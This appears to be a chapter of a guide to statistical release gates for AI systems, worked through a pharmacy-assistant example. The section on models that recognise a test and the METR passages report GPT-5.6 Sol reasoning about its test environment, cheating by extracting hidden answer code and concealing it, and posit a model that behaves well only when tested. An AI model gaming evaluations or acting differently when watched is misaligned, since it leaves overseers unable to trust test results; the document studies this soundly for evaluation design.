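A fixed limit stays the same when other products get worse, and it is easy to explain to patients. However, it can't show whether the new version is worse than version A. Version A is the natural comparator because the decision is whether to replace it. Testers can give both versions the same questions, so neither gets an easier set. But version A may itself be poor, and a first release has no predecessor.

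Patients probably expect the assistant to be as safe as a pharmacist. This comparison is fair only if the pharmacists answer the same questions with the same information and the graders don't know who wrote which answer. It also matters which pharmacists take part, because a specialist with an hour to spare sets a different standard from someone serving a queue.

At three in the morning, however, the alternative to the assistant may be a web search or no advice at all. Comparing the assistant with the situation without AI gives it credit for being available, which matters when the chain is deciding whether to offer one at all. But this comparator can be very easy to beat, and the rate is hard to measure because nobody records the advice that patients find for themselves.

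A rival's product is a useful comparator mainly when it is safer. If another chain's assistant gave dangerous advice in 0.02% of answers, the pharmacy would know that its own rate of 0.09% was avoidable. If the other chain's rate were higher, the pharmacy would learn only that the other chain had accepted more risk.

The chain can use several comparators if each has its own purpose. In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) describes a trial with three groups, given the new treatment, the existing treatment or a placebo, as the best design scientifically. Such a trial is often unethical because the placebo group goes without a treatment that works. Offline tests of an assistant don't have that problem, since no patient acts on the answers, so the chain can compare version B, version A and ordinary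 web search on the same stored questions.

### How much worse still counts as "no worse"

Requiring version B to beat version A on every measure would block many useful releases. The chain might accept a few more ordinary errors, such as a wrong pack size, from a version that answers much faster. It then has to specify how many more by setting a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss against the comparator that it accepts as "no worse".

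A test that finds no statistically significant difference is not enough. With 50 questions, testers would rarely find a significant difference between two versions even if one made twice as many errors. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains how drug trials avoid this problem. Researchers start by assuming that the new drug is worse than the existing one by at least the margin, and the trial has to refute that assumption. They calculate a confidence interval for the loss, and the drug passes only if the upper end of the interval is below the margin.

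Suppose version A makes ordinary errors in 2.0% of its answers and the margin is 1 percentage point. If the estimated loss is 0.5 points, version B passes with an interval from 0.2 to 0.8 but fails with one from −0.3 to 1.3, because the loss could then be larger than the margin. The FDA normally uses the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which is slightly stricter than the one-sided 95% bound in the pharmacy's gate.

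In the passing case, the whole interval lies above zero, so the test has shown that version B is worse. The FDA's guidance includes the same kind of result, in which a drug meets the non-inferiority standard but is inferior to the existing drug. Describing version B as "no worse than version A" in a release note would mislead patients here. The gate record should include the estimated loss as well as the verdict.

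The margin also needs a justification, and drug researchers develop theirs in two steps. They first use earlier placebo-controlled trials to estimate the existing drug's whole benefit, which the FDA calls M1. A new drug that falls short of the existing one by less than M1 is still better than placebo. They then decide how much of that benefit the new drug must preserve, which gives a smaller margin, M2. Researchers typically aim to preserve at least half of the benefit, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014).

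Suppose that pharmacy patients without an assistant would get a wrong answer 6% of the time. Version A's rate of 2.0% is an improvement of 4 points, so M1 is 4 points. A margin of 2 points would preserve half of that improvement, and the chain's margin of 1 point preserves three quarters. The chain still has to explain why three quarters is enough, but patients can see how much of the improvement they might lose.

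A margin that suits ordinary errors would be far too large for dangerous advice. A margin of one percentage point would allow 2,000 more dangerous answers a month, ten times the total that the fixed limit permits. The FDA's guidance covers only effectiveness, but the EMA's draft covers "non-inferior safety", where the trial has to rule out an unacceptably large increase in the risk of side effects. If the pharmacy sets a margin for dangerous advice, it needs to be a small fraction of 0.1%, and the fixed limit must still apply.

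A test that can't detect differences between versions makes it easier for a worse version to pass. If all the questions are easy, both versions get them right and version B looks no worse. The EMA points out that this is a particular problem for non-inferiority trials. A trial designed to show that a drug is better would fail if it couldn't detect differences. The pharmacy can check its test by including a version it knows to be bad, such as version A with its medicines database disconnected. If that version scores as well as the normal version A, the pharmacy can't rely on the test to approve version B.

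Live trials can also understate the difference when participants switch groups. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment and researchers still count them in their original group, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The same could happen in the pharmacy's trial if an overloaded version B passed some of its conversations to version A.

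### How small losses add up

Each comparison with the current version starts from a new baseline. Suppose the chain makes five releases, each with an error rate 0.5 points higher than the last. With enough test cases, each can pass a 1-point margin.

| Release | Error rate | Loss against the previous release | Loss against version A | Wrong answers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 2.0% | – | – | 4,000 |
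| 1 | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 5,000 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point | 6,000 |
| 3 | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 7,000 |
| 4 | 4.0% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points | 8,000 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | 9,000 |

The error rate has more than doubled, although no release in the chain broke the rule. Version A had a 4-point advantage over no assistant, and only 1.5 points of it remain. After three more releases like these, the error rate would reach 6%, the same as with no assistant.

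Medical researchers call it "bio-creep" when a slightly inferior drug passes its trial, becomes the standard treatment, and then serves as the comparator for the next drug. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original.

Gladstone and Vach asked how well the margins in real trials protect against accepting worse treatments. They took the margins and sample sizes of 174 non-inferiority trials and simulated each trial 10,000 times. Their middle scenario assumed that 69% of new treatments were truly worse than the existing one. On average, 52% of the treatments that passed were still worse. This result depends heavily on the assumed 69%, and it fell to 36% in a more optimistic scenario where half of the new treatments were worse. Both results count a treatment as worse even if the loss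 is tiny.

The remedy in *A victim of its own progress* (2026), a paper on migraine drugs, is to tie the margin at least partly to the comparator drug's original placebo-controlled trials. For the pharmacy, this means comparing every release with version A. Release 1 still passes, but release 2 fails because its loss is exactly 1 point and must be below the 1-point margin.

However, a fixed reference can become outdated. Version A has no information on medicines that came onto the market after its release, so its error rate on current questions may rise to 3.5%. A new version with an error rate of 4.4% would then be within the margin. The chain therefore also needs an absolute ceiling on the error rate, say 3%, that applies however badly the reference performs. The ceiling also helps if the supplier withdraws the underlying model and nobody can run version A any more.

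The ceiling can't replace the reference, because a ceiling alone would allow release 1 and release 2 to raise the error rate all the way to it. A later version should also become the new reference when it is clearly better. If a release lowers the error rate to 1.0% and version A remains the reference, the next release could almost triple that rate and still pass.

### What a laboratory trial compared

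A trial of AI help in biology shows how much a result depends on what the control group has. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners with laboratory work of the kind needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the other group, including the AI summaries in search engines. Participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 without human guidance.

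Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) with the internet alone. AI made no detectable difference on this measure, though the people with AI got further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers later pooled the data from all tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have moderately hindered people or substantially helped them.

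The lack of a significant difference does not show that AI added no risk. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If a gate allowed AI to make success at most twice as likely, this result would be a hold, because the interval includes 2. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case. The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

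The comparator determines what a trial measures. This trial measured how much all three companies' models together helped participants, compared with internet access alone. If both groups had been able to use the models from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and only one could also use OpenAI's, the difference between the groups would probably have been close to zero, even if AI as a whole had made participants far more successful. OpenAI could then have reported truthfully that its models added almost nothing, and so could each of the other two companies after a similar trial.

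The control group also differs from the baseline in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which rates a model "High" for biological and chemical risks if it gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Blocking LLMs in 2025 comes fairly close to that baseline, because ChatGPT had not been released in 2021. But the internet of 2025 contains four more years of videos and protocols. Participants could also only read forums and not ask anyone for help, whereas a person in 2021 could have posted a question. And since OpenAI doesn't give a number for "meaningful", two careful evaluators could disagree about whether an uplift of 1.4 times crosses the line.

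### Comparing with rivals

Marginal risk is the extra risk that a release adds to what already exists. There is a good argument for basing decisions on it, because a fixed limit doesn't account for what is already available. If anyone can download a model that gives certain dangerous instructions, withholding an equally capable model may prevent little harm, while everyone who would have used it for something useful loses out.

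The argument depends on what people would do if the system weren't launched. Suppose a second pharmacy chain is considering launching its first assistant, which gives dangerous advice in 0.15% of answers. Without it, some of the chain's patients will use the rival's assistant from the earlier table, which gives dangerous advice in 0.2% of answers, and the rest will ask a pharmacist, for whom the rate is 0.05%. The launch reduces dangerous advice only if more than two thirds of the patients would otherwise have used the rival's assistant. The chain might be able to find that out from a survey, but a frontier developer would have to estimate how many people with harmful intentions would switch to another company's model and how successful they would be with it.

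OpenAI's framework has a clause for this situation. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the framework came out.

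The conditions prevent developers from silently lowering their safeguards to match one another. But the condition on overall risk requires the kind of estimate that Koessler and colleagues consider too unreliable to decide a release, and part of OpenAI's estimate would have to cover a competitor's system. The requirement to be more protective than the other developer is also weak if that developer has almost no safeguards. If every company adopted the same clause, all the others could lower their safeguards to just above the level of the least careful one.

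Rivals also matter in OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The Preparedness Framework therefore combines a fixed comparator with a moving one. A model's biological capability is measured against 2021, so it counts as High however many similar models are on the market, but the safeguards it needs may depend on those other models. The later Frontier Governance Framework keeps the 2021 baseline. Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the clause on rivals may change.

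The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, makes more limited use of another model as a comparator. A developer can skip some of the work, such as independent external evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Normally the reference model must have been through the full risk assessment, and the developer must know enough about its design and safeguards to make the comparison. Few companies know that much about a competitor's closed model, so the reference will usually be one of their own. The provision is therefore closer to a comparison with an earlier version than to OpenAI's clause. A competitor's weak safeguards don't lower the standard, but a weak assessment of the reference model would carry over to its successors.

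The main objection to marginal risk is that the whole field can drift, just as the pharmacy did over five releases. Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a dangerous task without AI, and that each new model makes success 1.1 times as likely as it was with the best existing model. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little. After ten releases, success is about 2.6 times as likely as it was without AI, and 13% of novices complete the task. All ten releases would pass a gate that allowed up to 1.2 times the success rate with the best existing model. The same gate would have stopped the second release, at 1.21 times, if it had used 2021 as the comparator.

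A fixed baseline can delay a careful developer's release after the capability has become available elsewhere, when the delay no longer protects anyone. It also gets harder to test against, since nobody can recreate the internet of 2021 or find many novices who have never learned anything from a chatbot. Still, of the two comparators, only the fixed baseline can detect the accumulated change. A developer can keep it as the limit and treat a rival's release as grounds for requesting an exception.

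## How many test cases a gate needs

The pharmacy chain has set its limit for dangerous advice at 0.1% and now has to show that version B stays within it. Testers can only estimate the true rate from a sample of answers, and a version that exceeds the limit can get through a small sample without a mistake. The gate record therefore needs a minimum number of test cases, which the chain can calculate before testing.

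### The zero-failure rule

The simplest rule releases version B only if testers find no dangerous answers at all. If each answer is dangerous with probability p, it is safe with probability 1 − p, and n independent answers are all safe with probability (1 − p)^n. The chain wants a version at the limit to pass by luck at most 5% of the time, so it needs

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

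For p = 0.001 the result is 2,994.2, so the chain needs 2,995 cases without a failure. A version with a failure rate above 0.1% is even less likely to pass. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same number for AI safety tests, and 299 cases for a limit of 1%.

The chain can also use the formula in reverse to find the highest failure rate still compatible with a test with no failures. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, this upper bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

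| Cases without a failure | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Dangerous answers a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 5,900 |
| 500 | 0.60% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 600 |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

The rule goes back to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), they stressed that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero. Most public test sets for AI safety are too small to check a limit of 0.1%. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 cases. A model that responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts would have a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests.

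The pharmacy has enough questions from its 200,000 conversations a month, but pharmacists have to grade the answers. At five minutes each, 2,995 answers take about 250 hours. The chain can manage that, but a limit of one in a million would require about 3 million cases with no failures, which would take about 250,000 hours to grade.

Kaur suggests a different kind of evidence for harms that rare. Experts try to make the model fail, after testing their method on a model known to have the fault. If such a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, it is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model (90%) as against an unsafe one (10%). These rates are illustrative, and Kaur notes that developers almost never report how often their methods find a known fault. A hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, count as only one trial. Even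 a convincing result doesn't give the chain a rate per conversation to compare with its limit.

### How often a good version fails

The zero-failure rule often rejects versions whose failure rate is well below the limit. Suppose version B's true rate is 0.02%, a fifth of the limit. Its chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a failure is only 0.9998^2,995 = 55%. A version at half the limit passes only 22% of the time. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the same 22% for a failure rate of 0.5% and a limit of 1%.

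The remedy is to test more cases and allow a few failures. If the gate allows up to two, a version at the limit must have at most a 5% chance of producing none, one or two:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) + ½n(n − 1)p²(1 − p)^(n−2) ≤ 0.05

With p = 0.001, 6,300 cases are enough, and a version with a true rate of 0.02% passes 87% of the time. In each row of the table, a version at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

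| Cases | Failures allowed | Passes if true rate is 0.05% | Passes if true rate is 0.02% | Passes if true rate is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 4,750 | 1 | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 6,300 | 2 | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 10,520 | 5 | 57% | 98% | over 99% |

Finding two dangerous answers in 6,300 test cases is as good evidence as finding none in 2,995, since both give an upper bound of 0.1%. A gate can therefore allow two, though patients may find this odd. The developers should still try to fix whatever caused the two answers, but the repaired version is a different system and needs a new test.

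Version B can fail the test without being over the 0.1% limit. With one dangerous answer in 2,995, the best estimate of the rate is 0.03% and the upper bound is 0.16%. Testers would need to find seven dangerous answers to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is above 0.1%. One to six failures therefore mean a hold, and seven or more mean a block.

Adding cases to resolve a hold makes a version at the limit more likely to pass. Suppose the testers find one failure in 2,995 cases and continue to 4,750, where the table allows one. If they find a second, they continue to 6,300. Each row of the table is valid on its own, but using the rows in turn gives a version at the limit three chances, so it passes about 9% of the time instead of 5%. The chain should either choose one row in advance or divide the 5% between the attempts it plans. With two attempts at 2.5% each, the first needs 3,688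 cases with no failures.

### Comparing version B with version A

The chain also wants to show that version B makes no more ordinary errors than version A, which has an error rate of 2%. A margin of 1 percentage point allowed a series of releases to lose half a point each, so suppose the chain tightens the margin to 0.5 points. It again accepts a 5% chance of passing a version whose loss is as large as the margin. It also wants 80% power, meaning that a version exactly as good as version A should pass 80% of the time. The usual approximation is

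n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × variance ÷ margin²

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. If each version answers its own set of questions, each adds 0.02 × 0.98 to the variance, for a total of 0.0392. The chain then needs about 9,700 cases per version.

The chain needs far fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, doesn't affect the difference between them. If one version is right and the other wrong on 1% of questions, the variance of the per-question difference is about 0.01 and the chain needs about 2,470 questions. The 1% is invented, and the chain should estimate the real figure in a pilot, because at 3% it would need about 7,420 questions.

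*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a smaller saving on real data. Across 40 comparisons of language models on a public leaderboard, the unpaired calculation required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Kotawala also notes that many calculators give a sample size per group for separate samples, which a user may mistakenly adapt to paired data by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two models' results. With three of the five tools examined, this gives about half the number needed, because it leaves out the variance of one model. With half its questions, the pharmacy's test would have about 55% power instead of 80%.

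The margin affects the sample size more than anything else in the formula, since halving it quadruples the number of cases. Comparing rates of dangerous advice therefore takes a very large sample. If both versions have a rate of 0.05% and the margin is 0.02 percentage points, the chain needs about 154,000 cases per version with separate samples. Testing version B against the fixed limit takes far fewer.

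### Several gates and several candidates

If a version has to pass all five hard gates, the chance of releasing an unsafe one is no higher than the 5% allowed for a single gate. An unsafe version violates at least one limit, so it can be released only if it passes the gate for that limit by luck. Requiring it to pass the other gates as well can only lower its chance of release. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. It needs no correction for the number of gates, even if their results are related.

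Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, apply this principle to model releases. They simulated an update that was slightly worse than allowed in one of 32 slices. A gate that required proof of acceptable performance in every slice released it in 2.6% of trials. Another gate blocked updates only when harm was statistically significant after the usual correction for 32 tests, which makes harm harder to detect. It released the same update in 99.7% of trials.

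Retries are different because only one candidate has to pass. If ten unsafe candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, the same as for ten runs of one dangerous system. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 unsafe candidates, and it ended in a harmful release 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. For the pharmacy's ten candidates, this means allowing each unsafe candidate a 0.5% chance of passing, which takes 5,296 clean cases per candidate instead of 2,995.

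A gate usually needs fewer test cases if the developers choose one candidate using development questions and test only that one on questions nobody has used before. They can then try as many versions as they like during development without weakening the gate. If the candidate fails, Zhang and colleagues keep the old version in service and require new data for the next attempt, unless the plan already provided for a second one. Otherwise the developers could fix only the answers that failed and pass on the same questions without making the assistant safer elsewhere.

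The share of released versions that are unsafe can be much higher than 5%. Suppose the chain tests 100 candidates over several years. Ten have a true rate of 0.02%, and the other 90 are just over the limit. Under the zero-failure rule, about 5.5 good candidates and 4.5 unsafe ones pass, so 45% of the released versions are unsafe. This is close to the worst case, because candidates far over the limit almost never pass. Still, a gate can't make up for a development process that produces mostly bad candidates.

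*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) considers a pool with 100 flawed models for every good one. Each test passes a flawed model 30% of the time and fails a good one 5% of the time. A model must pass every test to be released, and the aim is for a released model to be good with 99% probability.

| Correlation between tests | Tests needed | Good models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
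| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | under 10% |

When tests are correlated, a flaw that gets past one tends to get past the others, so each additional test adds little. These results are calculated from a mathematical model, not measured on real tests, but they show why 50 variants of one safety test are a poor substitute for a few different tests. Pollanen also finds that if the tests are independent, requiring 15 passes out of 20 meets the same target and keeps almost all good models. The 15-of-20 rule applies only when all the tests measure the same requirement. As Pollanen points out, a model has to pass a separate check for each mandatory requirement.

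### Repeated runs and similar questions

All the sample sizes so far assume independent cases. Suppose the testers have only 300 questions and put each one to version B ten times. The 3,000 answers are not independent, because if version B misunderstands a question, it may well do so in several of the ten runs. And if none of the 300 questions mentions warfarin, no number of repetitions will reveal a mistake about it.

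Survey statisticians use the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to estimate the loss from repeating questions. Here m is the number of answers per question, and ρ measures how similar the results for the same question are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the effective number of cases.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective cases from 3,000 answers | Approximate upper bound if none fails |
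|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1,579 | 0.19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 545 | 0.55% |
| 1 | 10 | 300 | 1.0% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 almost doubles the bound. Kaur warns that this calculation is only a first approximation and recommends modeling the dependence statistically for the final figure. The pharmacy can avoid most of the problem by asking 3,000 different questions once each.

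Different questions can also resemble each other, for example if testers write them from a few templates. Kotawala looked at the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The test was too small to reliably detect a difference of the size observed for four of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking, and for six pairs after Kotawala allowed for similarity within subjects.

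Published results often lack the information needed for this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which counted 4 problematic prompts out of 328. The model answered each prompt five times, for a total of 1,640 answers, but the report did not give the number of harmful ones. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate of harmful answers, which is what matters to users. The gate record should include the number of prompts, the runs per prompt, and the number of failures counted both by prompt and by answer.

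The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes between accuracy on the questions in a test and accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of its statistical guidance, shows that the uncertainty is larger for the wider set, because the test contains only some of the possible questions. A release gate needs the accuracy on the wider set, because patients will ask questions that aren't in the test. The guidance also describes statistical models that separate variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. If most of the variation is between questions, the pharmacy should spend its grading time on new questions rather than on repeated runs of the same ones.

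Consistent results across runs don't show that a system works, either. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents recover from failed tasks. With one attempt per action, separate runs of one model agreed on the best recovery action 85.4% of the time, but the chosen action succeeded in only 1.4% of new attempts. The runs agreed because every action had failed, so all the actions tied for best.

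The calculations also assume that the test questions are a random sample of what patients ask. If the developers made up the questions, a test with no failures doesn't show how high the failure rate on real questions could be, no matter how many questions were tested. The chain should therefore draw its questions at random from real conversations and add cases for groups that a random sample would barely include.

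### Errors by the grader

A language model could grade the answers much faster than pharmacists, but it will miss some dangerous ones. If it misses 20% of them, a version whose true rate of dangerous answers is at the 0.1% limit will appear to have a rate of 0.08%. Putting 0.0008 into the zero-failure formula raises the required number of clean cases from 2,995 to 3,744.

This assumes the chain knows the 20% exactly. Suppose it estimated the figure by testing the grader on 100 answers known to be dangerous, of which the grader caught 80. At 95% confidence, the true share it catches could be as low as about 72%, which raises the requirement to about 4,160 cases. Even then, the chain runs two risks of error, one from the sample of answers and one from the check on the grader.

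False alarms are a bigger problem with rare failures. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, it will flag about 37 of 3,744 even if none is dangerous, and the zero-failure rule will almost never pass anything. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction for both kinds of error. In terms of failures, it is

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

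If the grader flags 1.079% of answers, catches 80% of dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, the corrected rate is 0.1%. But if the false-alarm rate is really 0.9%, the corrected rate is 0.23%, more than twice the limit. Lee and colleagues therefore also calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the grader. In one of their examples, it takes about 200 answers with human labels to make the interval narrower than 10 percentage points. That width may be good enough for measuring helpfulness, but it is a hundred times the pharmacy's limit. For dangerous advice, pharmacists should check every flagged answer, so that false alarms take up time but don't affect the result. They also need to check a random sample of the answers that the grader accepted, to see what it misses.

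The grader can also reverse a comparison if its error rates differ between the two versions. Suppose version A gives dangerous advice in 0.08% of answers and the grader misses 20% of it. Version B's rate is 0.10%, but its answers are more fluent and the grader misses 40%. The measured rates are then 0.064% for A and 0.060% for B, so the more dangerous version looks safer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting both models' scores with the same estimate of the grader's errors can bias the comparison in this way. The chain should check the grader separately on answers from each version.

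### Models that recognise a test

The formulas assume that the model behaves the same in a test as with users. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. This weakens the assumption, though it doesn't prove that the model behaved better because of the test.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of test questions and gives dangerous advice only when it doesn't recognise the test. Only about 300 of 2,995 clean cases then provide evidence about its normal behaviour, and the upper bound on its rate of dangerous advice to patients is about 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every test question, the clean result provides no evidence of that behaviour, and adding more questions of the same kind won't help.

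The pharmacy can reduce this problem with shadow evaluation, since questions from real patients contain no signs of a test. This is harder for an agent that takes actions, because somebody has to simulate the consequences, and the agent may be able to tell from the simulation that it is being tested.

Fewer observed faults could be a bad sign in future models. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly obvious, because that suggested OpenAI could also catch worse behaviour. If later models show much less cheating and concealment, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It thinks traditional pre-release testing can't rule this out.

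### What counts as a failure

A large sample can't fix a scoring rule that doesn't cover important cases. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a clear example. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

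| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same test runs. Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, but METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its view that the model was not far beyond the state of the art rested on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results from OpenAI.

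Suppose a gate allowed a time horizon of at most 100 hours. If METR counts cheating attempts as failures, the whole interval lies below the limit and the model passes. If it discards them, the interval includes the limit and the result is a hold. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is above the limit, which suggests a block, although the estimate is also beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Anyone who chooses the scoring rule after seeing the results can therefore choose whether the model passes.

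Counting cheating as failure lowers a model's estimated success rate. This is cautious for a gate on reliability, since users need the task done properly, but not for a gate on dangerous capabilities, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

The pharmacy chain will face smaller versions of this question when it counts failures. Version B may recommend ibuprofen in its first message and withdraw the advice in its second, after the patient mentions warfarin. It may give no answer because the software crashed. Two pharmacists may disagree about whether a dose is dangerous. If testers find one clearly dangerous answer and four disputed ones in 6,300 cases, version B passes if only the clearly dangerous answer counts as a failure, but fails if all five do. Before the test, the chain should write down how to count each kind of case. A third pharmacist should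 settle disagreements without knowing which version gave the answer.

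## Covering the groups and situations that an average hides

Version B can stay within the 0.1% limit overall and still be dangerous for one group of patients. The table divides the 200,000 monthly conversations by language and by whether the question is about a child. All the numbers are invented.

| Conversations | Per month | Rate of dangerous advice | Dangerous answers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
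| English, about adults | 162,000 | 0.05% | 81 |
| English, about children | 18,000 | 0.05% | 9 |
| Spanish, about adults | 18,000 | 0.05% | 9 |
| Spanish, about children | 2,000 | 4% | 80 |
| All | 200,000 | 0.09% | 179 |

Parents who ask in Spanish about a child's medicine get dangerous advice one time in 25. The overall rate of dangerous advice is still below the limit because these conversations are only 1% of the total. A random test sample of 2,995 conversations could easily miss the problem, because it would include only about 30 of this kind, and there is a 29% chance that none of those 30 would contain dangerous advice.

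The gate therefore needs limits for separate slices, which are subsets of the cases that testers report separately. Here, the slices need to combine language and age group. The rate is 4% for these parents' Spanish conversations about children, but only 0.45% for all Spanish conversations and 0.45% for all conversations about children, so separate results for each language and each age group would not reveal the problem.

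*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute made it more biased about others. The overall results showed no such side effect. But when the researchers separated the results by context, they found that the model had become significantly worse in ambiguous situations involving physical appearance, sexual orientation or disability.

### When a different mix reverses the comparison

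An average can also make the worse of two versions look better. Suppose the chain runs a live trial and pharmacists check 2,000 answers from each version for ordinary errors. The figures are invented, and the example ignores chance variation.

| Questions | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 10 errors in 1,000 (1.0%) | 27 errors in 1,800 (1.5%) |
| Complicated | 30 errors in 1,000 (3.0%) | 8 errors in 200 (4.0%) |
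| All | 40 errors in 2,000 (2.0%) | 35 errors in 2,000 (1.75%) |

Version B makes more errors on both kinds of question, but its overall error rate is lower because 90% of its questions were simple. This could happen if the chain first offered version B in a part of the app that people use for quick questions. If half of its questions had been simple, as for version A, its error rate would have been 2.75%, which is higher than version A's by more than the margin of 0.5 percentage points.

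Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) explains that the paradox arises when people combine rates from several groups without accounting for the groups' sizes, and that it involves no logical contradiction.

Even after the chain separates simple from complicated questions, dividing the results by another factor can reverse the conclusion again. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) shows how to construct data in which every additional factor does this. Rather than search for the right division, the chain can make sure that both versions handle the same mix of cases. In offline tests, it gives them the same questions. In a live trial, it assigns patients to the versions at random, so the two groups differ only by chance, even in respects that nobody recorded. Comparing version B this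 month with version A last month doesn't offer this protection.

### Choosing slices before the test

The chain should list its slices in the gate record before testing. Otherwise the product team could leave out the ones with bad results, and opponents of the release could keep dividing the data until they found a bad one. A slice should have its own limit if mistakes there could cause serious harm and there is some reason to expect more of them than elsewhere.

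| Basis for slices | Example at the pharmacy | Reason for a separate result |
|---|---|---|
| Who could be harmed | Children, pregnant women, patients with kidney disease | A dose that is safe for most adults may injure them |
| Language | Spanish | The model has probably learned from less Spanish text |
| Kind of request | Doses and interactions between medicines | An error is worse than one about opening hours |
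| Attack method | Someone claims to be a nurse to find out a lethal dose | A model that refuses the plain request may fall for the disguised one |
| Length of task | Conversations of more than 20 messages | The patient may have mentioned warfarin long before asking about ibuprofen |
| Tools and permissions | A later version that can order repeat prescriptions | A mistake becomes an action |

Length matters even more for agents that work through many steps. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step, it completes five steps without one about 95% of the time, but 50 steps only about 60% of the time. A test with mostly short tasks would make the agent look much more reliable than it is on long ones.

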